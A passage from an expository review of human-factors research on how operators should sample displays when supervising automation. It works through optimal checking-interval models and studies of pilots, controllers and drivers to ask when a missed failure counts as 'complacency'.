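| Pitch and roll | 36.4% | 39.1% | 41.9% | 43.8% |
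| Rate of climb | 14.4% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The model's average error across the seven runs was between about 1 and 3.6 percentage points per instrument. *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation* (Carbonell, Ward and Senders, 1968) had already reported that the simulation correlated well with the eye movements.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers adjusted some inputs after seeing how well they worked. They tried different values for the drift term and the thresholds, and sometimes switched between two sets of costs that a pilot had given. One pilot had erased his costs for the landing approach and written in new ones. The new costs gave distorted results, so the researchers used the old ones, which were still legible. Memmolo had first marked the rate-of-climb indicator as not applicable and later gave it a cost, but he hardly looked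 at it, and a cost of zero fitted best. Senders and colleagues suspected that the pilots' answers were less accurate because they had thought too much about a highly practised skill, and considered it premature to use the model to design cockpits.

The same flights showed a weakness in the sampling theorem. A pilot who corrects every small deviation keeps the pointers nearly still, but has to look at them often to do so. On Fisher's final approach, the theorem's predictions correlated negatively with his actual looks. Senders and colleagues concluded that simple sampling models apply to monitoring but not to controlling.

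They then considered what would happen if a machine took over control. A person might watch the instruments as closely as when flying by hand, in which case automation would reduce the manual work but not the looking. Or the person might watch them only as closely as monitoring requires. They predicted that people would behave more like monitors, though they had no data from automated flight. If they were right, automation is partly meant to reduce looking, and checking less often than manual control requires is not evidence of complacency.

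### How long a supervisor should wait

Carbonell's rule mainly determines where to look next. In 1970, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how long the supervisor of a process should wait between looks. In his model, the supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available. The supervisor chooses the waiting time with the best expected payoff, given the cost of a look, the cost of wrong control settings and what the supervisor knows about how the process changes.

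The calculation uses preposterior analysis, a statistical method for estimating the value of information before obtaining it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a process has drifted so far that its present setting will cost 100. Looking, and correcting the setting if needed, would save 5 on average, even though 95 looks in 100 would change nothing. A look that costs 8 is therefore not worth taking, but it would be if the chance of drift were 10%, because the average saving would then be 10.

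Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people's sampling with the optimal strategy for a task of this kind. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. Their results depended on the cost of sampling and the average squared error of their predictions. One consistent fault was avoiding long intervals between samples, even when these were optimal.

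People tended to look too often, which is the opposite of complacency. But the task was quite different from watching reliable automation, because the signal was always changing and participants had to keep predicting it. The result is not evidence that people also check too often when a system goes for months without failing.

Sheridan and Rouse also calculated the task conditions under which each person's choices would have been closest to optimal. Someone who looks too often, for example, may be acting as if the signal changed faster than it does. This makes a vague fault measurable and shows that the same behaviour can be a mistake under one set of assumptions and sensible under another.

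### Where people look, and where they should

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues drew on this work for a model called SEEV, which predicts how people divide their visual attention. The name stands for four influences on where they look. Salience is how conspicuous something is, as a flashing light is more conspicuous than a steady one. Effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that there will be something new to see, and value is how much the information matters. One common form of the model combines them as

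attractiveness = sS − efEf + exEx + vV

The small letters are weights for how strongly each factor counts. People look more often at areas that score higher. Other versions multiply expectancy by value, which is closer to Carbonell, who multiplied a cost by a term that grows with probability.

Expectancy and value are the parts that can prescribe behaviour. If the expectancies match how often things happen and the values match what is at stake, an ideal observer would mostly follow them. If the modeller instead enters what the operator believes, the two terms only describe the operator's behaviour. An operator who wrongly thinks that a system never fails will have a low expectancy and rarely look at it. The model can predict this, but that doesn't mean the operator is right to look so rarely.

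Salience mainly describes where people look rather than where they should look. A flashing advertisement attracts a driver's eye although it has no value to the driver. Following salience is a good strategy only if the designer has made the most urgent things the most conspicuous. Effort affects both where people look and where they should look. Moving the eyes to a distant display takes time that the operator could spend on something else, so the best schedule includes fewer looks at it. But people may also be biased, avoiding an awkward turn of the head more than the lost time justifies.

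The best evidence of fit is for the prescriptive half. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, by Wickens, Goh and colleagues, 12 instrument-rated pilots flew a realistic simulator while watching for other aircraft outside and reading back messages from air traffic control. Depending on the condition, they received traffic information and instructions by ear, on a display, or both. The researchers took their model of expected value from an earlier experiment, which makes this a harder test than Carbonell's. The model accounted for 94% of the variance in where the pilots looked, and for 90% in a second experiment.

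Even a fit this good does not show that the pilots looked at everything often enough, because a few areas that get most of the looks can dominate it. In the Link trainer, the model fit Fisher's turn very closely overall, but its figure for his airspeed indicator was a third too low. The display that shows whether automation is working usually gets only a small share of the looks, so even a large relative error there could have little effect on the fit.

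A good fit also doesn't prove that people have learned what to expect. Modellers often base expectancy on bandwidth, but fast-moving displays are also salient, so some scanning that seems well judged may be due to movement catching the eye, as the experiment that blocked peripheral vision suggested.

Researchers also use the model to predict bad monitoring. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) described how NASA used SEEV to guide the attention of simulated operators in the MIDAS software. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) set out to test a version called N-SEEV against 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected, safety-critical events. Salience and effort are essential for predicting what real pilots will overlook.

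### A square-root rule

Costs and reliability together determine how often an operator should check an automated system. Suppose the system fails at random, on average λ times an hour. Each check costs c and reveals any existing failure, which the operator corrects at once. Each failure costs k for every hour it goes unnoticed.

If the operator checks every T hours, there are 1/T checks an hour, costing c/T. Failures are equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so each lasts T/2 hours on average before the operator finds it. The failures therefore cost about λkT/2 an hour, provided that they are rare enough for two in one interval to be unlikely. The total cost per hour is about

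c/T + λkT/2

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/λk)

λ corresponds to expectancy in SEEV, k to value and c to effort. Salience has no counterpart because the operator in this example sees nothing without checking.

If c = 1, λ = 0.01 (one failure in 100 hours) and k = 200, the best interval between checks is one hour and the total cost is 2 an hour. If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval rises to ten hours and the cost falls to 0.2 an hour. The operator should then check less often, but only by a factor of ten.

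In this example, continuing to check the more reliable system every hour would cost 1.01 an hour, about five times the minimum, with nearly all of it from needless checks. Cutting the checks in proportion to the failures, to one every 100 hours, would cost the same, with nearly all of it from failures that went unnoticed for 50 hours on average.

The square root depends on damage building up steadily. Suppose instead that a failure does no harm if the operator finds it within six minutes, but costs a fixed 5,000 after that. With one failure in 100 hours, the best schedule is a check every six minutes, which costs 10 an hour and prevents an expected loss of 50 an hour. If failures become 100 times rarer, the expected loss without any checks is only 0.5 an hour, and the best schedule is never to check. The best schedule stays at one check every six minutes until failures become rarer than one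 in 500 hours, then switches to no checks at all. A designer who found that unacceptable would have to add an alarm or make checking much cheaper.

An operator may not know the failure rate either. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in 1,000 hours. At that rate, and with the costs above, the square-root rule still gives a checking interval of 1.8 hours. If the true rate is one failure in 10,000 hours, the best interval is ten hours, but the operator has not yet seen enough to know that. Caution with a new system can therefore be reasonable even if it later proves unnecessary.

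### When the cost of a failure is uncertain

The cost of an unnoticed failure is often the hardest figure to estimate. Suppose the true value of k could be 20 or 2,000 instead of 200, while failures still occur once in 100 hours and a check still costs 1.

| Cost of an unnoticed failure per hour (k) | Best interval | Total cost per hour at the best interval | Total cost per hour if checking hourly |
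|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 1 hour | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2,000 | 19 minutes | 6.32 | 11.00 |

A tenfold error in k changes the best interval by a factor of about 3.2. An operator who checks every two hours is checking too rarely if k is 200, but more often than necessary if k is 20. Counting the operator's checks more accurately would not settle which is the case.

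Checking half as often as the rule prescribes, or twice as often, raises the total cost by 25%, and smaller errors raise it by less. An operator who checks slightly less often than the calculated rate therefore does little harm, and the inputs to the calculation are rarely accurate enough to show that the shortfall is real.

Uncertainty about k also does not justify using the middle estimate. If the three values are equally likely, their average is 740, because the highest is much larger than the others. Checking about every 31 minutes, roughly twice as often as under the middle value, then gives the lowest expected cost. If the highest value is much less likely than the others, the interval should be longer.

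### Whose costs count

People also disagree about costs because different people bear them. An operator who supervises an automated pump at a chemical plant might get a reprimand for an unnoticed leak (k = 2). The company would lose material and production (k = 200), and the leak might be a health hazard for people living nearby (k = 20,000). If a check costs 1 in all three cases and there is one failure in 100 hours, the best interval is ten hours for the operator, one hour for the company and six minutes for the neighbours.

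The neighbours would want even more checking, since they do not pay for it. A calculation for everyone would count all the harm and the full cost of the checks, whoever bears it. In this example the best interval would still be about six minutes, because the neighbours' losses are so much larger than anyone else's. Somebody would then have to provide the staff and time for ten checks an hour.

The employer controls much of that cost, because each check takes the operator away from duties the employer assigns. If added duties raise c from 1 to 4, the employer's best checking interval doubles from one hour to two, even by its own estimate of the damage. If it then accuses the operator of complacency for not checking every hour, it is ignoring a cost it created.

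Unlike the pump operator, pilots share the danger with their passengers. Aviation also has a conventional order of priorities: fly the aircraft, navigate, communicate, then manage the systems. This gives pilots a standard that does not depend on their private preferences. But an order of priorities does not provide the ratios that these calculations need. It ranks flying above talking to air traffic control, but does not specify how many looks at the altimeter are worth one radio call.

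Carbonell avoided the problem by asking the pilots for their own costs, which suited the model's purpose of predicting where they would look. But this is a poor way to judge whether they looked often enough, because a pilot who cared too little about altitude and rarely checked it would fit the model perfectly. Estimating the costs from the pilot's looks, which Senders and colleagues also suggested, would make this worse, because almost any neglect could then be explained as a preference. To show that someone undersampled, a researcher has to get the costs from something other than the behaviour being judged.

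The complacency experiments of the 1990s raise the same difficulty in a milder form. The gauge malfunctions were simulated and had no real consequences, so participants may have lost almost nothing by missing one. The researchers wanted them to behave as if the malfunctions mattered, but without a scoring rule, participants had to guess how much weight to give them.

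## The argument that only undersampling counts as complacency

Moray and Inagaki's objection to the complacency experiments grew out of this work on sampling. They set it out in *Attention and complacency* (2000), and Moray returned to it in a short paper of 2003, *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour*. As Parasuraman and Manzey and Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

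1. Attention is limited, so an operator with several displays can only look at each of them from time to time.
2. Reliable automation rarely needs correcting, so it warrants few looks.
3. Some failures begin and end between looks, so even an operator who looks at the best possible rate will miss some.
4. A missed failure therefore does not show that the operator was complacent.
5. Only an operator who looks less often than the best rate is complacent.

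The first four steps are about how monitoring works. The fifth is a proposal about how to use the word "complacency", so someone could accept the first four and still think that complacency is an attitude.

Under this argument, people can still rely on automation too much. *自動化システムに対する信頼と過信* ("Trust and overtrust in automated systems"), a page from Inagaki's laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, lists the 2000 paper among the laboratory's research on how design can prevent both too much trust and too little.

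### Limited attention and reliable machines

Bagheri and Jamieson attribute to Moray and Inagaki the assumption that an operator can monitor only one source of information at a time. They also cite Moray's estimate that experienced operators spend at least half a second on each look, which allows at most two looks a second across all displays. They call the assumption a conservative approximation, and it is somewhat too strict, because people can notice fast pointers in their peripheral vision.

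Attention also fades over time. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review which found that monitoring got worse within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. They suspect there is a biological limit on how long people can stay vigilant, though they grant that the evidence does not decisively establish one. Moray and Inagaki's argument does not depend on such a limit, because even an operator who never tired would have to look at one display at a time and could miss a failure on another.

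The second step is harder to accept because it treats some inattention as correct. Sharpe and colleagues warn that as AI tools for tasks such as reading medical scans become more reliable, the people who check them will probably disengage further and be least prepared when a tool makes a mistake. By Moray and Inagaki's reasoning, some of that disengagement is justified, because each check of a more reliable tool is less likely to find an error and people could use the time for something else. How much is justified depends on the harm an undetected error would do.

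### How many failures the best monitor misses

A small calculation can test whether the best monitor really does miss failures. Suppose a system fails λ times an hour on average, and each failure is visible for w hours. If the operator looks during that time, the failure does no harm. Otherwise it costs K. Each look costs c, and because the operator has other duties, looks come at random moments, on average r times an hour. The chance that no look falls within the w hours is e^(−rw), so the total cost per hour is

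rc + λK·e^(−rw)

The total is lowest when one more look would cost as much as it saves, and at that point the share of failures that the operator misses is

c/(λKw)

As long as looks cost something and a miss does limited damage, this share is above zero. (If it comes to 1 or more, the best policy is not to look at all.)

Suppose the system fails once in 1,000 hours and each failure is visible for six minutes. If a miss is 20,000 times as bad as having to look once, the best monitor looks about 7 times an hour and misses half the failures. If a miss is 200,000 times as bad, the best monitor looks about 30 times an hour and misses 5%.

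| Looks per hour | Failures missed | Cost per hour if a miss costs 20,000 | Cost per hour if a miss costs 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 17.8 | 151.2 |
| 7 | 50% | 16.9 | 106.3 |
| 15 | 22% | 19.5 | 59.6 |
| 30 | 5% | 31.0 | 40.0 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 60.0 | 60.5 |

The calculation implies that more reliable automation need not make misses rarer. Failures occur λ times an hour, and the best monitor misses a share c/(λKw) of them, so misses occur c/(Kw) times an hour, whatever the value of λ. If a miss costs 200,000, that is one miss in 20,000 hours. Suppose the manufacturer then makes the system ten times as reliable. The best monitor cuts back from 30 looks an hour to 7 and misses half the failures instead of 5%, but misses still occur once in 20,000 hours because failures are ten times rarer. The only benefit is that the operator has more time for other work. Misses become rarer only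 once failures themselves occur less than once in 20,000 hours, when the best monitor no longer looks. An investigator who knew only that operators used to catch 95% of failures and now catch half would probably conclude that they had become complacent.

These results depend on the operator looking at random times. An operator who could look exactly every six minutes would catch every failure at a cost of 10 an hour, which is less than the cost of any random schedule in the table that catches at least half. If all failures lasted six minutes and the operator could keep perfect time, the best monitor would either catch every failure or, if misses had a low enough cost, never look.

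But failures usually vary in how long they last. Suppose half are visible for two minutes and half for ten, and a miss costs 20,000. The best regular schedule is then to look every ten minutes, which costs 14 an hour in total and misses 40% of failures. Looking every two minutes would catch them all but cost 30 an hour. So the third step of the argument holds whenever other work makes looks irregular or some failures are too brief to be worth catching, and most operators face at least one of these conditions. The step could fail for an operator with a single display, a timer and faults that always develop slowly.

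### What a missed failure is evidence of

A miss can be evidence of complacency, although Moray and Inagaki were right that it is not proof. An operator who looks less often is more likely to miss a failure, so a miss should make an investigator somewhat more suspicious.

How strongly a missed failure suggests undersampling depends on how many failures the best monitor would miss. Suppose the investigator initially thinks it equally likely that the operator was looking at the best rate or at half that rate. If the best monitor misses half of all failures, an operator who looks half as often misses 71%. One miss then raises the probability that the operator was undersampling only slightly, from 50% to 59%. If the best monitor misses only 5%, an operator who looks half as often misses 22%, and one miss raises the probability to 82%.

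The second figure is high partly because it starts from a probability of 50%. If only one operator in ten looks that rarely, the same miss raises the probability from 10% to about a third. Repeated misses by the same operator would be much stronger evidence, but operators of reliable systems may see only a few failures in a career.

Even to decide how much weight to give a miss, the investigator must therefore estimate what a good monitor would have missed. This supports Bagheri and Jamieson's reading of the 2000 paper, that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying optimal behaviour.

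### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical

Moray's 2003 paper sorts operators by comparing their sampling rate with the optimum. A complacent operator samples less often than the optimal rate. A eutactic operator samples at the optimal rate. A sceptical operator samples more often. "Eutactic" comes from the Greek for "well ordered". (Bagheri and Jamieson spell it "eutectic", which is a metallurgist's term for the mixture with the lowest melting point.)

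In the example where a miss costs 20,000, an operator who looks 3 times an hour is complacent, one who looks 7 times is eutactic, and one who looks 15 times is sceptical. If a miss costs 200,000, the operator who looks 15 times an hour is also complacent, although nothing about that operator has changed.

Under this classification, an operator can be complacent even if no failure has happened. Someone who ignores an important display through a year without failures is complacent, while a eutactic operator, who samples optimally, is not complacent even if they miss a failure. The experiments of the 1990s recorded only detection, so they could not distinguish these cases.

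Including scepticism makes it clear that an operator can check too much. In the first example, looking 15 times an hour costs more in total than looking 3 times. Many people would still prefer the sceptical operator, perhaps because they think a miss costs more than 20,000. If so, they disagree with the figures, not the classification. A suspicious operator can also do harm by acting on a false alarm. Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御は楽ではない* ("Supervisory control is not easy"), notes that operators who mistakenly shut down a healthy system may face criticism for the time and money lost.

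Hardly anyone will sample at exactly the optimal rate, so without some margin almost every operator would be either complacent or sceptical. The operator who looks 3 times an hour instead of 7 misses 74% of failures rather than 50%, but the total cost rises by only about 5%, and "complacent" is a harsh word for so small an increase. A researcher who uses the classification therefore has to decide how large a shortfall matters, because the optimal rate does not determine that.

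### Blame and design

Moray and Inagaki also wanted to restrict the word because it can blame operators for the effects of poor design. The calculation shows how design can cause misses even when the operator is eutactic. When a miss costs 20,000, the best monitor misses half the failures. If the designer makes each failure visible for 12 minutes instead of six, the best rate is still about 7 looks an hour, but the share missed falls to a quarter. Moving the display so that each look costs half as much also reduces the share missed from half to a quarter, though the best monitor then looks about 14 times an hour.

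Bainbridge (1983) had already pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers leave operators the tasks they cannot automate, including monitoring. Sharpe and colleagues go further than Moray and Inagaki. They regard a tired operator's lapse of attention after hours at a poorly designed display as primarily a failure of system design, since decades of research had made the lapse predictable.

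These writers defend operators in two situations. A eutactic operator who misses a failure did nothing wrong, so the charge of complacency is false. Other operators do undersample, but because the design misled them, as when a green "OK" light stays on during a malfunction. By Moray's standard these operators are complacent, even if most of the blame belongs to the designer. Restricting the word to undersampling therefore protects only the first group. To protect the second, one would have to find out why they undersampled, and one cannot learn that by counting how often they looked.

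Designers could reasonably ask to be judged by the same standard as operators. Making failures visible for longer also costs money, and at some point the extra safety is no longer worth it. A well-designed system will therefore let some failures go unnoticed, so a missed failure does not by itself show bad design or complacency.

Moray later applied this kind of modelling to a real accident, although it involved a driver reading signals and not an automated system. In 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal near Ladbroke Grove in London and ran into the path of an express. In *Quantitative modelling in cognitive ergonomics*, Moray, Groeger and Stanton (2016) combined a mathematical model with the public inquiry's report, data from the train's recorder and engineering reports to estimate the probability that the driver had seen the signals, identified their state and checked them. Their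 method led to recommendations about signal design and placement and about speed limits, which are matters for the railway and not the driver.

### Whether anyone can calculate the optimum

Critics of an optimal standard can point out that people rarely know the bandwidth of a real signal. Experimenters choose the bandwidths of their gauges, but an altimeter's bandwidth depends on the weather, the aircraft and whether a pilot or an autopilot is flying. The sampling theorem also leaves out the effort of checking a gauge and the harm that can come from missing a change.

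These are good objections to using the theorem as the standard, but a normative model does not have to rely on it. The calculation above uses the time for which a failure is visible, the failure rate, and the penalties for looks and misses, but not bandwidth. Researchers can measure how long a failure is visible by introducing failures in a simulator. The failure rate and the penalties are harder to settle.

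A rough range for the cost of a miss can be enough to show whether an operator is undersampling. If a miss in the example costs between 20,000 and 200,000, the best rate is between about 7 and 30 looks an hour. An operator who looks twice an hour is undersampling on any estimate in that range, and one who looks 40 times is not. An investigator should leave operators who look between 7 and 30 times an hour unclassified, because whether they are undersampling depends on the estimate.

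Sometimes nobody can estimate even a range for how often an operator should have looked, and Moray and Inagaki's position then implies that nobody can show the operator was complacent. Difficulty in working out what an operator should have done is hardly evidence that the operator failed to do it, though defenders of the term may find it too convenient that this clears operators of the complex systems that are hardest to model. An investigator can still report how often the operator looked and explain why that seems too seldom, without claiming to have measured a shortfall.

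### What the operator could have known

An operator usually knows less about a system than the person who calculates the optimum. Suppose the manufacturer says that a system fails once in 10,000 hours, but the true rate is once in 1,000. If a miss costs 20,000, the best policy is zero looks an hour at the stated rate and 7 at the true rate. An operator who believes the manufacturer and never looks is complacent when judged by the true rate, but eutactic when judged by the information available.

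The true rate is the right standard for deciding whether the monitoring was adequate, and so whether the operator needs better information or equipment. It is fairer to judge blame by what the operator knew or could reasonably have found out. An investigator who uses the true rate to establish undersampling and then blames the operator for it has switched standards.

Experience may not correct the error, because operators learn only about the failures they notice. Suppose an operator starts at the best rate, 7 looks an hour, and catches half of all failures. If nobody reports the others, the system will seem to fail once in 2,000 hours instead of once in 1,000. At that apparent rate, the best policy in the example is not to look at all, and an operator who stops looking will never discover the mistake. A careful operator would allow for the unseen failures, but that requires knowing how many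 are likely. The participants in the 1993 experiment were in a similar position. The best remedy is feedback, such as maintenance records that show operators which failures they missed.

Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance describes, distinguishes people who do not perceive a risk from people who perceive it but do not find it threatening enough to act on. Both may undersample, in which case both are complacent under Moray's classification. In the calculation, the first kind of operator puts λ too low and the second puts K too low. Telling operators how often the system fails could help the first kind but would do little for the second, so an investigator who wants to prevent a recurrence needs to know which kind is involved.

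### A rate that nobody could keep up

A model's optimum may also require more looking than any person could manage. Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an optimum for a flight simulation using a model that assumed people looked at the screen all the time, but participants had to look away regularly to use the keyboard. The researchers therefore treated the optimum as a reference for comparing strategies, not as a goal for participants. Since everyone falls short of such a standard, falling short is not enough by itself to show complacency.

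One reply is to build human limits into the model, so that the optimum is the best a person could do. This works well for fixed limits, such as the time it takes to move the eyes or press a key, but it is less clear how to treat fading attention. If the model leaves it out, the optimum cannot be reached towards the end of a long watch, but if the model treats every decline in attention as unavoidable, no lapse can count as undersampling.

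The evidence suggests that operators have some control over how well they keep watching, but not full control. Sharpe and colleagues accept that motivation has a real but modest effect on vigilance, and they report that caffeine and the drug modafinil can substantially reduce the decline in vigilance without eliminating it. One way to represent this partial control is to raise the cost assigned to each look as the operator tires. If a miss costs 200,000 and fatigue doubles the cost of a look, the best rate falls from 30 looks an hour to 23, and the share of failures missed doubles to 10%. An operator who makes only five looks an hour is still undersampling. But someone has to decide how much fatigue raises the cost of a look, and Sharpe and colleagues note that there are not even agreed limits on how long people should monitor without a break.

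### The right rate for the wrong reasons

An operator can also sample at the optimal rate by luck. A pilot might never think about whether the autopilot is working but glance at its display seven times an hour because it is next to the clock. If seven is the optimal rate, this pilot is eutactic under Moray's classification, though most people would call the pilot careless. An anxious, overloaded pilot who manages only three looks an hour counts as complacent under the same classification.

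The pilots' attitudes do not matter for predicting which failures they will catch. A pilot who looks three times an hour will catch the same share of failures whether smug or anxious. Attitude does matter for predicting what will happen when conditions change. The pilot who checks the display by the clock will probably not look more often when the autopilot becomes less reliable. Researchers can test for this by varying the failure rate or the consequences of a miss and seeing whether the person's sampling changes as it should. Matching the optimum in several conditions is much better evidence of judgment than matching it in one, which could be luck.

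Moray's choice of words makes the difficulty worse. "Complacent" and "sceptical" describe attitudes in ordinary speech, but Moray defines them only by how often the operator looks. "Undersampling" and "oversampling" would describe the same behaviour without suggesting anything about the operator's state of mind. A reader who learns that an operator was complacent in this sense may still hear an accusation, which Moray and Inagaki wanted to avoid.

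An operator can sample at the right rate and still monitor poorly. Suppose an operator makes all seven looks in the first five minutes of each hour. If failures are visible for six minutes, those looks catch only about 18% of them, compared with 50% for seven looks at random moments and 70% for seven at equal intervals. Judged by sampling rate alone, all three patterns would count as eutactic. A better standard would also cover when the operator looks, and allow for good reasons to look at uneven intervals, such as a take-off or an unusual reading. That would make the comparison fairer, but it would require a more detailed model of the work and a record of every look.

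## Comparing operators' monitoring with a calculated optimum

Moray's test for complacency compares how often an operator looked with how often the operator should have looked. Researchers have used eye trackers to measure how often air traffic controllers, students and drivers looked, but have rarely calculated how often they should have.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. Controllers who missed a conflict while using the aid had looked at the radar display less than under manual control. This is better evidence than the experiments of the 1990s because it connects missed failures to less looking. But it does not show that the controllers looked less than the situation warranted, since each look is less likely to reveal something new when an aid does part of the work.

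Suppose an unaided controller has to find ten conflicts an hour by looking, and an aid finds nine of them, leaving one for the controller. If harm builds up steadily while a conflict goes unnoticed, the square-root rule reduces the best rate of looking by a factor of about 3.2. A controller who looks half as often as under manual control is therefore looking more than necessary, while one who looks a fifth as often is undersampling. The right reduction is probably smaller in practice, because controllers also watch the radar to keep track of traffic and plan instructions. These comparisons also assume that the manual rate was optimal, which it may not have been.

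Studies of drivers often use manual driving as the baseline. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (2022) cites a simulator study in which drivers spent 74.5% of the time looking at the road ahead when they drove manually and 54% when the car drove itself. The drivers were free to do other things during automated driving, so the drop does not show neglect. The same paper mentions glances away from the road of up to 40 seconds by drivers who were responsible for supervising a driver-assistance system and received no reminders to pay attention. Glances that long would fail any sensible standard, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than a kilometre in 40 seconds.

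Most differences are less extreme. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) summarises evidence on hands-off driving at Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must still watch the road. Drivers' gaze becomes more scattered, and they look less at the centre of the road and at safety-critical areas. The drop in looks at safety-critical areas is the most worrying change, though its importance depends on how often drivers needed to look there. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers in a simulator checked the speedometer less often while the automation was driving. This is roughly optimal under a sampling model if the car is holding its speed.

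### The 1993 experiment with an eye tracker

In the 1993 experiment, the researchers had watched participants' eyes informally on video and seen no systematic difference in scanning between the groups. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (2004), repeated the experiment with equipment that recorded gaze 30 times a second. Twenty-four people who had never used the simulation did the same three tasks for four half-hour sessions, divided into 12 ten-minute blocks in all. The automation had the same two levels of reliability as in 1993. Reliability stayed high for six people, stayed low for another six, and alternated for the other 12, half of whom started with high reliability.

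The group with constant, highly reliable automation detected the smallest share of failures. It did worse than the variable groups even in the blocks where their automation was equally reliable, so the rarity of failures alone cannot explain the result. But the group with constant, less reliable automation did about as well as the variable groups, whereas in 1993 the two constant groups had not differed significantly. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure had unintentionally differed from the original, because they could not obtain some details of that experiment.

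The eye tracker showed that the group with constant, highly reliable automation also left the longest gaps between looks at the gauges. Across participants and blocks, longer gaps went with lower detection, with a correlation of −0.57. So the length of the gaps accounted for about a third of the variation in detection, which leaves plenty of room for luck, the timing of individual looks and looking without noticing. (The correlation is based on 189 observations, although 24 people and 12 blocks would give 288, so about a third of the data seem to be missing.)

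This group's gaps grew longer over the first three blocks, then shortened from the fourth block and approached those of the other groups. The detection scores had not shown this change. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that the shortening counts against complacency, which they expected to appear after long exposure to reliable automation. However, a statistical test did not show that the groups' gaps changed differently over time. With only six people in each group, the apparent recovery could be chance.

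Their other argument concerned attitudes. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own performance. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and the people with constant, highly reliable automation were the least confident in their ability to monitor the gauges, which seems inconsistent with self-satisfaction. They may have suspected that they were missing failures, because they knew the automation was imperfect but saw few mistakes. However, the test for differences in trust had low statistical power (0.3), so it would probably have missed a real difference. Also, people who trusted the automation more left longer gaps between looks and caught fewer failures.

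These results make contentment a less likely explanation for this group's poor detection, but they do not show that the group looked often enough. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged that more general conclusions would require a comparison with an optimal sampling rate.

### An optimum that ignores reliability

Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an optimum in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a cost to a person's whole strategy for dividing attention among the tasks. The best strategy has the lowest cost, and it was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data that they or others had already reported, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost but became more efficient over time. The researchers again considered this inconsistent with complacency.

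This optimum seems to contradict Moray and Inagaki, who argued that reliable automation needs to be checked less often. The task's design suggests why the optimum might not depend on reliability. A failure stays visible for ten seconds whether the automation misses two malfunctions in a block or seven, so a person who wants to catch them all has to look just as often in either case.

Even a calculation that includes costs can produce this result. Suppose a person looks at the gauges every T seconds, where T is at least ten. Each look costs 1, each missed failure costs K, and the automation fails n times in a ten-minute block. The total cost per block is then

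600/T + nK(1 − 10/T)

If K is greater than 60/n, every increase in T raises the total, so it is best to look every ten seconds. If K is smaller, every increase in T lowers the total, so it is best never to look. The threshold is K = 30 with two failures per block and about 9 with seven. So if missing a failure is more than 30 times as bad as looking once, the best interval is ten seconds for both kinds of automation.

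The result changes if people cannot look at regular intervals. When looks come at random moments, each extra look catches fewer additional failures than the one before, and the number of looks worth making depends on how often the automation fails. The best average interval between looks is then 10/ln(nK/60) seconds, if nK is greater than 60.

| Timing of looks | Cost of a miss (K) | Best interval with two failures per block | Best interval with seven failures per block |
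|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 100 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Regular | 20 | Never look | 10 seconds |
| Random | 100 | 8.3 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Random | 20 | Never look | 11.8 seconds |

The two conclusions are therefore compatible. The optimal rate of looking can stay the same regardless of reliability if missing a failure is bad enough and the operator can look just often enough to catch every failure. The optimal rate falls as reliability rises if looks are irregular, or if misses do so little harm that some are worth accepting. Moray and Inagaki were also concerned with automation that fails far less often than the system in this experiment. If the simulated system failed once in 1,000 hours, looking every ten seconds would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 360,000 times as bad as a look.

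If the best strategy really was the same in every condition, the reliability of the automation does not justify the longer gaps between looks in the group with constant, highly reliable automation. The extra time away from the gauges did not noticeably help with the other work, since the groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management. Looking every ten seconds would also have taken little time. At Moray's estimate of half a second per look, it would take 5% of a person's time, or 20% if each of the four gauges needed a separate look.

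The improvement over time is evidence against the idea that reliable automation gradually made people less attentive. It does not show that they sampled often enough at the start, or even at the end. By Moray's definition, the group was probably complacent in the early blocks and became less so. Bagheri and Jamieson reached a different conclusion because they treated complacency as developing with exposure.

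### Limits for drivers that do not depend on a crash

An optimum is harder to calculate for driving than for a simulation with four gauges, because drivers supervise assistance systems on many different roads. Safety bodies have instead set fixed limits on looking away. Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars in Europe. According to *Designing an Experimental Platform to Assess Ergonomic Factors and Distraction Index*, its protocol classes a driver as distracted after a single glance of at least three seconds away from the road ahead, or after more than ten seconds of such glances within 30 seconds. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) reports that UN Regulation No. 171 requires newly approved driver assistance systems to use the driver's gaze to detect visual disengagement, with head posture as a fallback.

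An investigator can apply a limit like Euro NCAP's without knowing whether a crash followed. But the three-second limit is the same on an empty motorway as at a busy junction, however reliable the assistance system is. A driver can also satisfy it while looking in the wrong place, for example by staring straight ahead for 30 seconds while a car approaches from the side.

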